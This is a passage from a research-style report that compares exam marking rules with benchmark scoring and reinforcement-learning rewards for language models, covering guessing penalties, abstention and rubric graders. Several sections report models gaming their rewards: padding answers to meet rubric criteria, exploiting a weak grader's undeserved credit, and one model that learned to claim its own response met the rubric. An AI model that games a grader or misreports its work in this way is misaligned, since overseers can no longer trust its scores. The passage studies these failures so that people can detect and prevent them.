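A program that gives a mark whenever it finds a key phrase will make the word-spotting error every time. It would credit "the vessels widen" whatever came next, so a contradiction rule in its mark scheme would have no effect. Tisi and colleagues wrote in 2013 that computer marking needed much more work before it could replace examiners, except on some questions with fixed answers. Today's language models can compare statements across a whole answer, which a contradiction rule requires.

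A high rate of agreement with human examiners wouldn't prove that a model applies the rule on conflicting answers. If 2% of answers contain a conflict, a model could miss every conflict and still give the right mark on 98% of answers. Testers need to look separately at answers that contain both a right and a wrong statement, and count how often the model gives credit that the rule forbids.

A program's consistent errors would also be easier to exploit than an examiner's. A candidate can't know which examiner will read a script, but if a program always misses a contradiction phrased in a certain way, m is 1 for that phrasing, and anyone who discovered the phrasing could hedge without risk.

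### The missing experiment

Neither Bramley, Child and colleagues nor Morin and colleagues changed a list or contradiction rule while keeping everything else the same. They also did not observe whether candidates write differently when they know about such a rule. Morin and colleagues recommend clearer guidance on mixed answers and propose testing whether it reduces disagreement.

An experiment could test list rules by telling randomly assigned groups of candidates that examiners will use hits-only marking, a first-n rule or a cancelling rule. Everyone would answer the same questions, and the results would count towards a real grade. Examiners would mark every script under all three rules. Comparing the groups under the same marking rule would show how the announcement changed what candidates wrote, while the differences between each script's three marks would show the effect of the rule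 itself.

The researchers would also need a separate measure of knowledge. After collecting the scripts, they could ask candidates whether each of a dozen metals is magnetic and how sure they are. This would show which of their listed answers the candidates believed, and so how often each rule penalised hedging and how often it penalised an honest mistake. The most valid rule would be the one whose marks best matched this separate measure.

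To test contradiction rules, researchers could take real answers that deserve a mark and make several versions of each by adding a conflicting statement, an unrelated error or a harmless fact. Only half of the examiners would have an explicit contradiction rule. Each examiner would see only one version of an answer, with no earlier marks on it. If the rule works, examiners who have it should refuse the mark for the conflicting version more often than examiners without it, but no more often for the other versions. Researchers could also give the answers to a language model, with and without the rule, and compare its errors with the examiners'.

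## Guessing penalties in the testing and training of language models

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks use number-right scoring, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence, because developers always treat models like students in an exam, where guessing is a better strategy than admitting ignorance.

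### How benchmarks reward guessing

Their proof uses the same argument as the one for exams. If abstaining always scores zero, giving the most likely answer scores more on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive is clearest in multiple-choice benchmarks, where even a random pick has a fair chance of being right. On an open-ended question, a random guess gains almost nothing.

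Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model gives replies to real users a grade out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may still get a lower grade than a reply with factual errors.

A later version of the paper, published in Nature, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report these results:

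| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

A leaderboard that counts right answers puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

Benchmarks can encourage models to guess in two ways. Developers may train a model on benchmark-like questions and reward only right answers, which teaches it to guess. They may also use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, and so favour those that guess. The training experiments described below support the first claim. For the second, Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects developers' choices. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini despite the newer model's lower SimpleQA accuracy, so that score can't have been the only consideration.

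### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t).

This is the exam break-even rule, t = c/(1 + c), solved for c, the penalty for an error. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 75% sure then expects 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, the same as for abstaining. At 80% it gains 0.2 on average by answering, and at 70% it loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. The Nature version has the correct figure.)

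The standard exam penalty depends on the number of answer options, and open questions have none. Kalai and colleagues instead calculate the penalty from how sure the model should be before it answers, so the penalty can be larger where an error would do more harm.

They acknowledge that the SAT, AP and several Indian entrance exams have penalized wrong answers. They go further by proposing that each question state the threshold, and that developers apply this to the main benchmarks instead of creating separate tests for hallucination. The Nature paper mostly uses the equivalent rule in which a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t.

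Its experiment tests whether stating the rule would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. On the ordinary benchmark, abstaining lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject this method. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

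The method also slightly improved accuracy under instructions to always guess. But in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the comparison involves two different methods.

### Benchmarks that count errors

SimpleQA's grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but developers often report only the share that are correct. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), SimpleQA's creators also suggested a score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer.

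AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, makes negative marking its main score. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. With c correct answers, p partly correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the score is

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

This is right-minus-wrong scoring, with a break-even probability of 50%. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly, but its published error figures imply that it got about 49% wrong, for a score of about −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

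Scores have risen sharply since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, yet Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on it. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most answers right, 68%, but scores only 46. The published figures are enough to work out how these two models would compare under other penalties:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
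|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | about 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Claude leads if the penalty is below about half a mark, and Gemini leads if it is higher. This assumes that neither model would change its answers, although a model told about a penalty of 3 might abstain more often.

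The AA-Omniscience prompt does not state the penalty for a wrong answer. It says only that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, which is true for any penalty above zero. A model that answers when it is at least 20% sure and one that answers only when it is at least 80% sure both follow this instruction, so their scores depend partly on how close each comes to the unstated threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to unstated penalties in general, and note that no single model can be best at every threshold unless it is told which one applies.

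Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, i/(p + i + a), which is the share of errors (i) among all responses that were not fully correct, including partially correct answers (p) and abstentions (a). This rate can mislead when one model answers more questions correctly than another. A model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 40 abstentions has a rate of 20%. If it instead answers 20 of the skipped questions correctly, its rate rises to 33%, even though it makes no more errors.

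### Charging for errors in training

In training, a developer can build the penalty into the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They also trained a comparison version with a two-way reward, which gave −1 for abstaining as well as for a wrong answer.

The training method generates several responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If one response is wrong and another is "I don't know", the two-way reward gives both −1, so training favors neither. The three-way reward gives the abstention a higher score, so the model becomes more likely to abstain.

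Wei and colleagues trained the models on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark. These are the results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when it could consult retrieved documents:

| Version | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

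The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention, which is direct evidence that rewarding only right answers teaches a model to guess. The three-way reward halved the errors but lowered the share of right answers by about four percentage points. Compared with the untrained model, it cut errors from 53.1% to 20.5% when tested without documents and averaged over four benchmarks, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%.

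They also varied the reward for abstaining. If it is a, answering is worthwhile when 2p − 1 is greater than a, so the break-even probability is (1 + a)/2:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the exam formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining gives the best balance, but they scored the models by right answers minus wrong answers, which also gives abstentions zero. If an abstention earns half a mark, the model trained on that rule scores 51.6 and the model trained with zero scores 49.2.

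*TIAR* (2026) criticises this kind of reward for fixing the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are, and proposes one that changes during training. A fixed threshold isn't a flaw in itself, because the threshold should depend on the harm an error does, and harder questions already lower the model's chance of being right. Difficulty matters more to whether the model can learn the rule.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested larger penalties. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. With no penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell by nearly half, to 6.25%, and right answers fell by one percentage point, to 87.6%. With a penalty of 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. The larger penalty is worthwhile only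 if an error is about ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

Developers have begun to use such rewards alongside others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an abstention reward that made up about 3% of a language model's reinforcement learning, and reports that the model learned to abstain selectively.

### Fear of loss and fairness

Guessing penalties can disadvantage exam candidates who dislike risk. Reinforcement learning gives a model no similar reason to accept a lower average reward to avoid risk. In the TruthRL experiment, the model abstained less often over training on questions where at least one of its sampled responses was right, and more often on questions where every response that didn't abstain was wrong.

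The GPT-5-mini results allow a rough version of the Maastricht experiment, in which medical students went back and answered their "don't know" items. When GPT-5-mini was instructed always to guess, its abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously skipped, so skipping them scored better than guessing under right-minus-wrong scoring. The Maastricht students, by contrast, lost marks by choosing "don't know".

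Models can still be too cautious. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the instructions set a threshold of only 10%. But the objection that penalties are unfair to cautious candidates has much less force for models, because no one loses a university place when a model abstains too often.

A penalised score still mixes a model's knowledge with its tendency to answer, so the objection about validity remains. This is easier to address with models than with exam candidates, because testers can give a model the same questions with and without a penalty, and the first attempt need not affect the second. Reporting right answers, errors and abstentions separately also helps.

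### How a penalty can teach blanket refusal

A model that always abstains never loses marks, so training may lead it to do this before it has learned to solve the problems.

Mohamadi and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10, the model for a time abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but later on only about 10% of them. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

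Even with a penalty of 20, which sets the threshold at 95%, a weak model the same size as the one that refused every puzzle could learn a much better strategy. When the researchers scored the model trained with a penalty of 10 using a penalty of 20 instead, it averaged 0.559 per puzzle, compared with zero for refusing them all.

*KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and traces it to the way training compares responses. Early in training, the model gives only wrong answers and abstentions to many questions, so abstaining keeps earning an above-average reward. Once every response to a question is "I don't know", all the responses get the same reward, and the model can learn nothing more from comparing them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues'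 proposal.

Exam candidates don't face this problem in the same form, because they study before the penalty applies. The comparison suggests that developers should teach a model to solve problems before penalizing its errors heavily. They can also choose the questions carefully, as Beam's developers did by including some within the model's knowledge and some beyond it, and avoiding those on which its responses would all earn the same reward.

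Even without a penalty for wrong answers, training a model to abstain can also make it refuse other kinds of questions. Wei and colleagues tested an older method that trains a model to copy "I don't know" as the answer to questions it had failed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unlike the factual questions used in training, the model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model. The version trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

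### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues' proposal works only if models adjust to the penalty stated in the question. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right averages −9.1 points per question, whereas it would score zero by always abstaining.

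The four models in the Nature experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, so it isn't clear why one found a response and the other found almost none.

The models in Moon's experiment responded to wording that suggested abstaining, and hardly at all to the threshold number. The experiment used 12 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training, and 1,000 short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

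A tester who saw only the rise from 20% to 91% might conclude that the models had understood the penalty. Examiners' wording can affect students similarly.

The models might have ignored the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. Moon checked this by telling them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, then asking whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Better knowledge of their own accuracy would not have been enough to make these models follow the threshold, though larger models may do better.

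Stating the penalty matters less in training, because the model can learn the threshold from the rewards, but it learns only one. In the logic puzzle experiment, the model trained without a penalty averaged 0.837 when errors were not penalized and −2.36 when each error carried a penalty of 20. A user who wants quick ideas and one who is checking a drug dose need different thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single model on several penalties, with the current one stated in the prompt, but it adjusted only weakly. Moon trained a model on stated thresholds and found that it did not follow new ones consistently.

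### When confidence is wrong

An overconfident model, like an overconfident exam candidate, can lose marks even if it answers only when its confidence is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 75%, a right answer earns 1 mark and a wrong one loses 3. A model that is 80% confident but right only half the time averages 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1 per question, instead of the 0.2 it would average if its confidence were accurate.

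A developer can correct for this by measuring how often the model is right at each level of confidence, then applying the threshold outside the model. In Moon's experiment, this guaranteed that the models never answered more questions as the threshold rose. But the correction did not always transfer. When Moon worked it out on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, the models scored lower than with the simple line about abstaining.

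Training can also reward honest confidence, using the scoring rules described earlier for exams. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration of large language models* (2026) compares several such rewards. A model rewarded only for correctness got 17% of answers right, but its stated confidence was 81 percentage points too high on average. Rewarding only the accuracy of its confidence, with a quadratic or logarithmic rule, left the model with no right answers.

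Under the quadratic rule, a model can lose less by giving a nonsense answer than a plausible one. It loses the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, it loses p(1 − p) on average. An answer that is 60% likely to be right therefore loses 0.24 on average, while a nonsense answer with a stated confidence of zero loses nothing. An exam candidate who assigns probabilities to printed options can't avoid a loss this way, because one of the options must be right.

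Adding a mark for a correct answer removes the advantage of giving a nonsense answer. The average reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly. If correctness carries less weight than honest confidence, a nonsense answer can again score higher than one with a small chance of being right, so *Abstention as an Action* concludes that correctness must carry the greater weight.

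## List and contradiction rules applied to rubric rewards

A rubric reward works like hits-only marking when every criterion rewards the presence of something. Each exam method for discouraging shotgun answers has a possible counterpart in rubric rewards, but researchers have tried few of these counterparts directly.

### Reward formulas with penalty criteria

A rubric can include penalty criteria, which have negative weights and describe faults. Let P be the total of the positive weights and N the total size of the negative ones. Let T be the sum of the weights of all the criteria that the response meets, so that each fault lowers T. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, use the weighted sum

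R = T/P

This equals 1 for a response that meets every positive criterion and commits no faults, and it can fall below zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the same sum but clips it to between 0 and 1, so that a negative total counts as zero. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give credit for each fault that the response avoids:

R = (T + N)/(P + N)

Suppose that a rubric has 10 points of positive criteria and two penalty criteria, worth −5 and −3:

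| Response | T | Weighted sum | Clipped sum | Credit for avoiding faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 7 points, no faults | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Earns nothing, no faults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Earns 4 points, first fault | −1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Earns 4 points, both faults | −4 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.22 |

The weighted sum and the formula with credit for avoiding faults always rank responses to the same prompt in the same order, just as deducting marks for errors in an exam is equivalent to giving credit for omissions. They also have the same effect in GRPO, the training method that all three papers use, because GRPO divides the differences between the rewards for responses to one prompt by the spread of those rewards, so a change of scale makes no difference. The clipped sum is not equivalent to the other two, because it gives the last three responses the same reward.

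Scores from different formulas are not comparable. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same responses in two ways on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.212 under the benchmark's own formula, which divides by the positive points, and 0.474 under a formula that gives credit for avoiding faults.

### Errors that no criterion names

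Suppose that a user asks how the body cools itself in hot weather, and the rubric is:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that blood vessels near the skin widen | 4 |
| Explains that sweat evaporates | 3 |
| Advises drinking water | 2 |
| Uses clear language | 1 |
| Tells the reader to ignore signs of heatstroke | −3 |

A short, accurate response that doesn't mention drinking water earns 8 of the 10 positive points, for a reward of 0.8. The model then adds a paragraph that advises drinking water, but also claims that normal body temperature is 40°C and that the liver makes sweat. The longer response meets all four positive criteria and neither error triggers the penalty criterion, so even a grader that applied the rubric perfectly would give it a reward of 1.0.

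The developer could add a penalty criterion for any false statement about the body. At a weight of −3, the longer response would earn 7 points and score 0.7, less than the short one. At −1 it would score 0.9, so the extra paragraph would still raise the score. The penalty has to be larger than the 2 points that the paragraph earns. If such a paragraph contains an error with probability q, adding it at a weight of −3 earns 2 − 3q points on average, which is a gain when q is below two-thirds.

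Even then, the second error adds no penalty, because the grader decides only whether the response meets the criterion, not how many times. Under a cancelling list rule in an exam, both errors would count.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case. A response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric, which a language model generated from the question, checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full reward.

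### What training on such rubrics did

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, with only positive weights. In each subject they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the rest of the training the same. Three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel, which had no influence on the training.

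Before training, the researchers compared each grader with the panel's majority verdict on 1,000 prompts per subject. The strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and in most of its mistakes it gave credit where the panel gave none.

To find out whether the model was learning to exploit such mistakes, the researchers looked every 25 training steps at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

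| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The panel judged that most of the credit the model was gaining by the end of training with the weak grader was undeserved. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine. HealthBench scores, which came from another grader, were consistent with the panel's judgment. With the weak grader, these scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the model kept nearly all of its improvement.

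The panel can make mistakes. Its members matched expert labels about as closely as experts match each other, and the strong grader was about as accurate as the panel members. But the exploitation rate is a conservative estimate because it requires all three members to reject a criterion.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how likely the model would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This measure rose and fell with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training grader's scores did not provide this warning sign, because they kept rising until the end of training or nearly the end.

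A better grader did not solve the whole problem. For the medical model trained with the strong grader, the panel judged pairs of responses from before and after training. With the rubric in front of them, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the responses on scales from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
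|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is what one would expect from a candidate under hits-only marking. Responses nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As the model met more of the criteria that reward including something, its responses contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria it met. The model could therefore make more errors just by writing more, without becoming less accurate per claim.

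The instructions to the judges who had no rubric may explain part of the reversal. The researchers told these judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. This is close to a cancelling rule, and judges with other instructions might have objected less. Their ratings on HealthBench questions followed the same pattern but fell much less overall, from 4.64 to 4.41.

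The lack of negative weights may matter less than it seems, because a positive criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" has the same effect on training as a penalty criterion of the same size. The rubrics included such criteria, but the criteria that required the grader to check whether the response was true carried only 3.6% of the weight. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding targeted penalty criteria or changing the balance of weights, but they tested neither. They also trained only one model for each combination of settings.

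### Criteria that compensate for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up scores for separately graded criteria, which lets a response miss the most important criterion and make up the points with easier ones. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water, although the decision is much harder to get right.

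The researchers first tested the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by only 0.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Both of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise, because just rephrasing an answer changed the reward by about a point.

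They then trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its HealthBench score on criteria written for each question, the kind of score that training optimises. Appropriateness is its score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. A language model graded the responses on both sets. Training on the usual sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

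The proposed remedy is to sort the criteria into two to five groups. A response earns the combined weight of a group's criteria if it meets all of them, and otherwise earns nothing for that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that forfeits the group's credit.

This resembles an exam mark that requires both parts of an answer. Suppose a scheme offers one mark for saying that blood vessels widen and another for explaining that this releases heat. A candidate has a 90% chance of giving the fact and, independently, a 20% chance of giving the explanation. With separate marks, the candidate scores 1.1 on average, and raising either chance by 10 percentage points adds 0.1. If the candidate must give both parts to earn either mark, the average is 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36. Raising the chance of the fact to 100% would then add only 0.04, while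 raising the chance of the explanation to 30% would add 0.18, so the candidate has more reason to work on the part they usually miss.

The results for several versions of the reward, averaged over three training runs each, were:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate criteria, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
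| Separate criteria, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way a developer combines criteria matters. The other two-thirds of the loss remained, so this result doesn't rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics omit important faults.

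Giving partial credit for a group worked about as well as the strict "all or nothing" condition, so that condition was not essential either. Having the grader read the whole checklist and give one score out of ten, which resembles levels-based marking, also worked about as well.

Grouping also depends on the grader requiring every part of a grouped criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and found that the most common fault, at 33%, was accepting one part of a criterion that required two. The strong grader made this mistake less often than the weak one, but it made up a similar share of each grader's errors. Longer groups give a grader more opportunities to make this mistake.

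Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a stricter condition for questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional, and a response that fails any essential criterion gets no reward, so extra detail can't make up for a wrong answer. Their models scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points higher across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for checkable final answers. But the method included several other changes, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from this condition.

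Neither kind of condition stops a model from adding material once it has met the requirements. The groups' scores are still summed, and the model trained on rewritten groups wrote 9,800 characters on average, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. But in writing tasks, training on the ordinary sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, so the damage depends on the subject and the kind of rubric.

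### What the exam devices would require

Each exam device needs something from the prompt, the rubric and the grader:

| Device | Prompt | Rubric | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quota | States how many answers the user wants | Sets a maximum | Counts separate answers |
| First-n reading | States a number or a place for the answer | Says which answers count | Separates the answers and keeps their order |
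| Cancellation | States a number, if only surplus errors count | Sets a deduction for each error | Finds and counts the errors |
| Reject list | No change | Names wrong statements and the credit each one blocks | Recognises them in any wording |
| Contradiction rule | No change | Applies the rule to each credited fact | Compares each fact with the whole response |

None of the experiments described here limited the number of answers in a response, and some rubric criteria set only a minimum. One example from Mahmoud and colleagues gives credit for listing at least three symptoms, whereas a quota would require exactly three. A model that lists ten symptoms is more likely to include three acceptable ones, and the criterion doesn't penalise the other seven. Criteria that ask for lists of items carried 18% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' sample.

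Developers have limited length instead, with disappointing results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the maximum length made responses 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. Limiting length is a poor way to limit the number of answers, since the list of six metals at the start of this report is only six words long. Yu and colleagues give no reward to responses over the maximum length, but this rule has the same weakness.

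The nearest equivalent to first-n reading is to read the answer from a fixed place. In their benchmark tests, Yu and colleagues tell the model to reason first and then put its final answer in the last box. Reading the last answer makes more sense than reading the first if the model works towards a decision as it writes.

In training, for criteria with a checkable answer, the researchers have one model extract the answer from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program then compares the two. They tested this on 250 responses that discussed the problem, sometimes mentioning the correct answer several times, but never chose a final answer. These were the closest thing to shotgun answers in the experiments. The grader wrongly credited 11.5% of them. This rose to 15.7% when the extracting model could see the correct answer, and to 15.1% when the grader judged the responses without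 the checking program.

First-n reading could also be useful for grading longer advice. In one example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the instruction to call emergency services first appears after 2,165 characters. A grader that looked for it only in the opening sentences would give no credit for it. The researchers did not try this kind of grading.

**Cancellation.** None of these experiments deducted points for every error in a response. Wang and colleagues trained on HealthBench rubrics, which include penalty criteria, but did not compare the results with training on the same rubrics without the penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a reweighted version of its reward that tripled the weight of critical criteria and turned criteria asking for needless tests into small penalties. Appropriateness did not improve, though only 2.6% of the criteria became penalties.

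A true cancelling rule would be harder to apply than a penalty criterion. An examiner marking a list of metals can check each one quickly, but the grader of a 5,800-character medical response has to divide it into claims and judge each one, including claims the rubric's author never considered. A grader that missed most errors would do little to deter them, and one that marked correct claims as errors would train the model to say less even when it was right.

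**Reject lists.** A failure clause works like an examiner's "reject" label, because it blocks credit for one group of criteria whatever else the response contains. In the experiment on edited answers, adding a needless high-risk test lowered the reward by 5.8 points under grouped criteria with failure clauses but raised it by 0.3 under the ordinary sum. After training, removing most of the clauses lowered appropriateness only from 36.8 to 34.5, which is similar to the variation between training runs. As with a mark scheme, the clause can catch only the faults its author foresaw.

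Graders may also need a list of things to ignore. Wang and colleagues found that one of their models had learned to praise its own work. When asked for a physics derivation, it described the steps it was supposedly taking and claimed that its response met the rubric's criteria. The grader gave it full marks. By the end of training, keyword searches flagged 75.2% of this model's responses to science questions. When the researchers told the same grader not to credit such claims and had it re-mark the flagged responses, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The average score of a model trained differently before reinforcement learning fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

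These claims resemble the neutral responses in a mark scheme. The instruction to ignore them revealed the problem, but the researchers applied it only after training, so they did not test whether it would have prevented the habit.

### Contradiction conditions in graders' instructions

SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions described in the previous section, has an explicit contradiction rule. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, give the grader the question and a reference answer, and tell it to mark a response correct only if it contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it. They illustrate the rule with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst:

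| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Names Weghorst and adds when he scored | Correct |
| Names Virgil van Dijk and Weghorst | Incorrect |
| Names Weghorst, then adds an uncertain guess at van Dijk | Incorrect |
| Says it doesn't know | Not attempted |

Scottish examiners apply much the same rule to "red green". Naming a second player gains nothing, even if the response expresses uncertainty. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reproduces a fuller version of the grader's instructions, which allows hedging as long as the response includes the whole answer and nothing incorrect, so "Weghorst, I think" is acceptable.

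Wei and colleagues checked the grader informally by reading 300 graded responses, 100 from each category, and disagreed with it on two. They don't report how many of the 300 named both a right and a wrong answer, so the check doesn't show how reliably the grader applies the rule to such responses.

In a later, broader version of the rule, *Cortex* (2026) instructs its grader to also mark a response incorrect if it "adds a false claim". Suppose a response names Weghorst but says the match took place in Brazil, when it was in Qatar. This doesn't contradict the reference answer, so it would be correct under Wei and colleagues' definition but incorrect under the broader one. SQA's chemistry and biology instructions differ in the same way. The broader rule is also harder to apply, because the grader can check the player's name against the reference answer but has to rely on its own knowledge to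 check the location.

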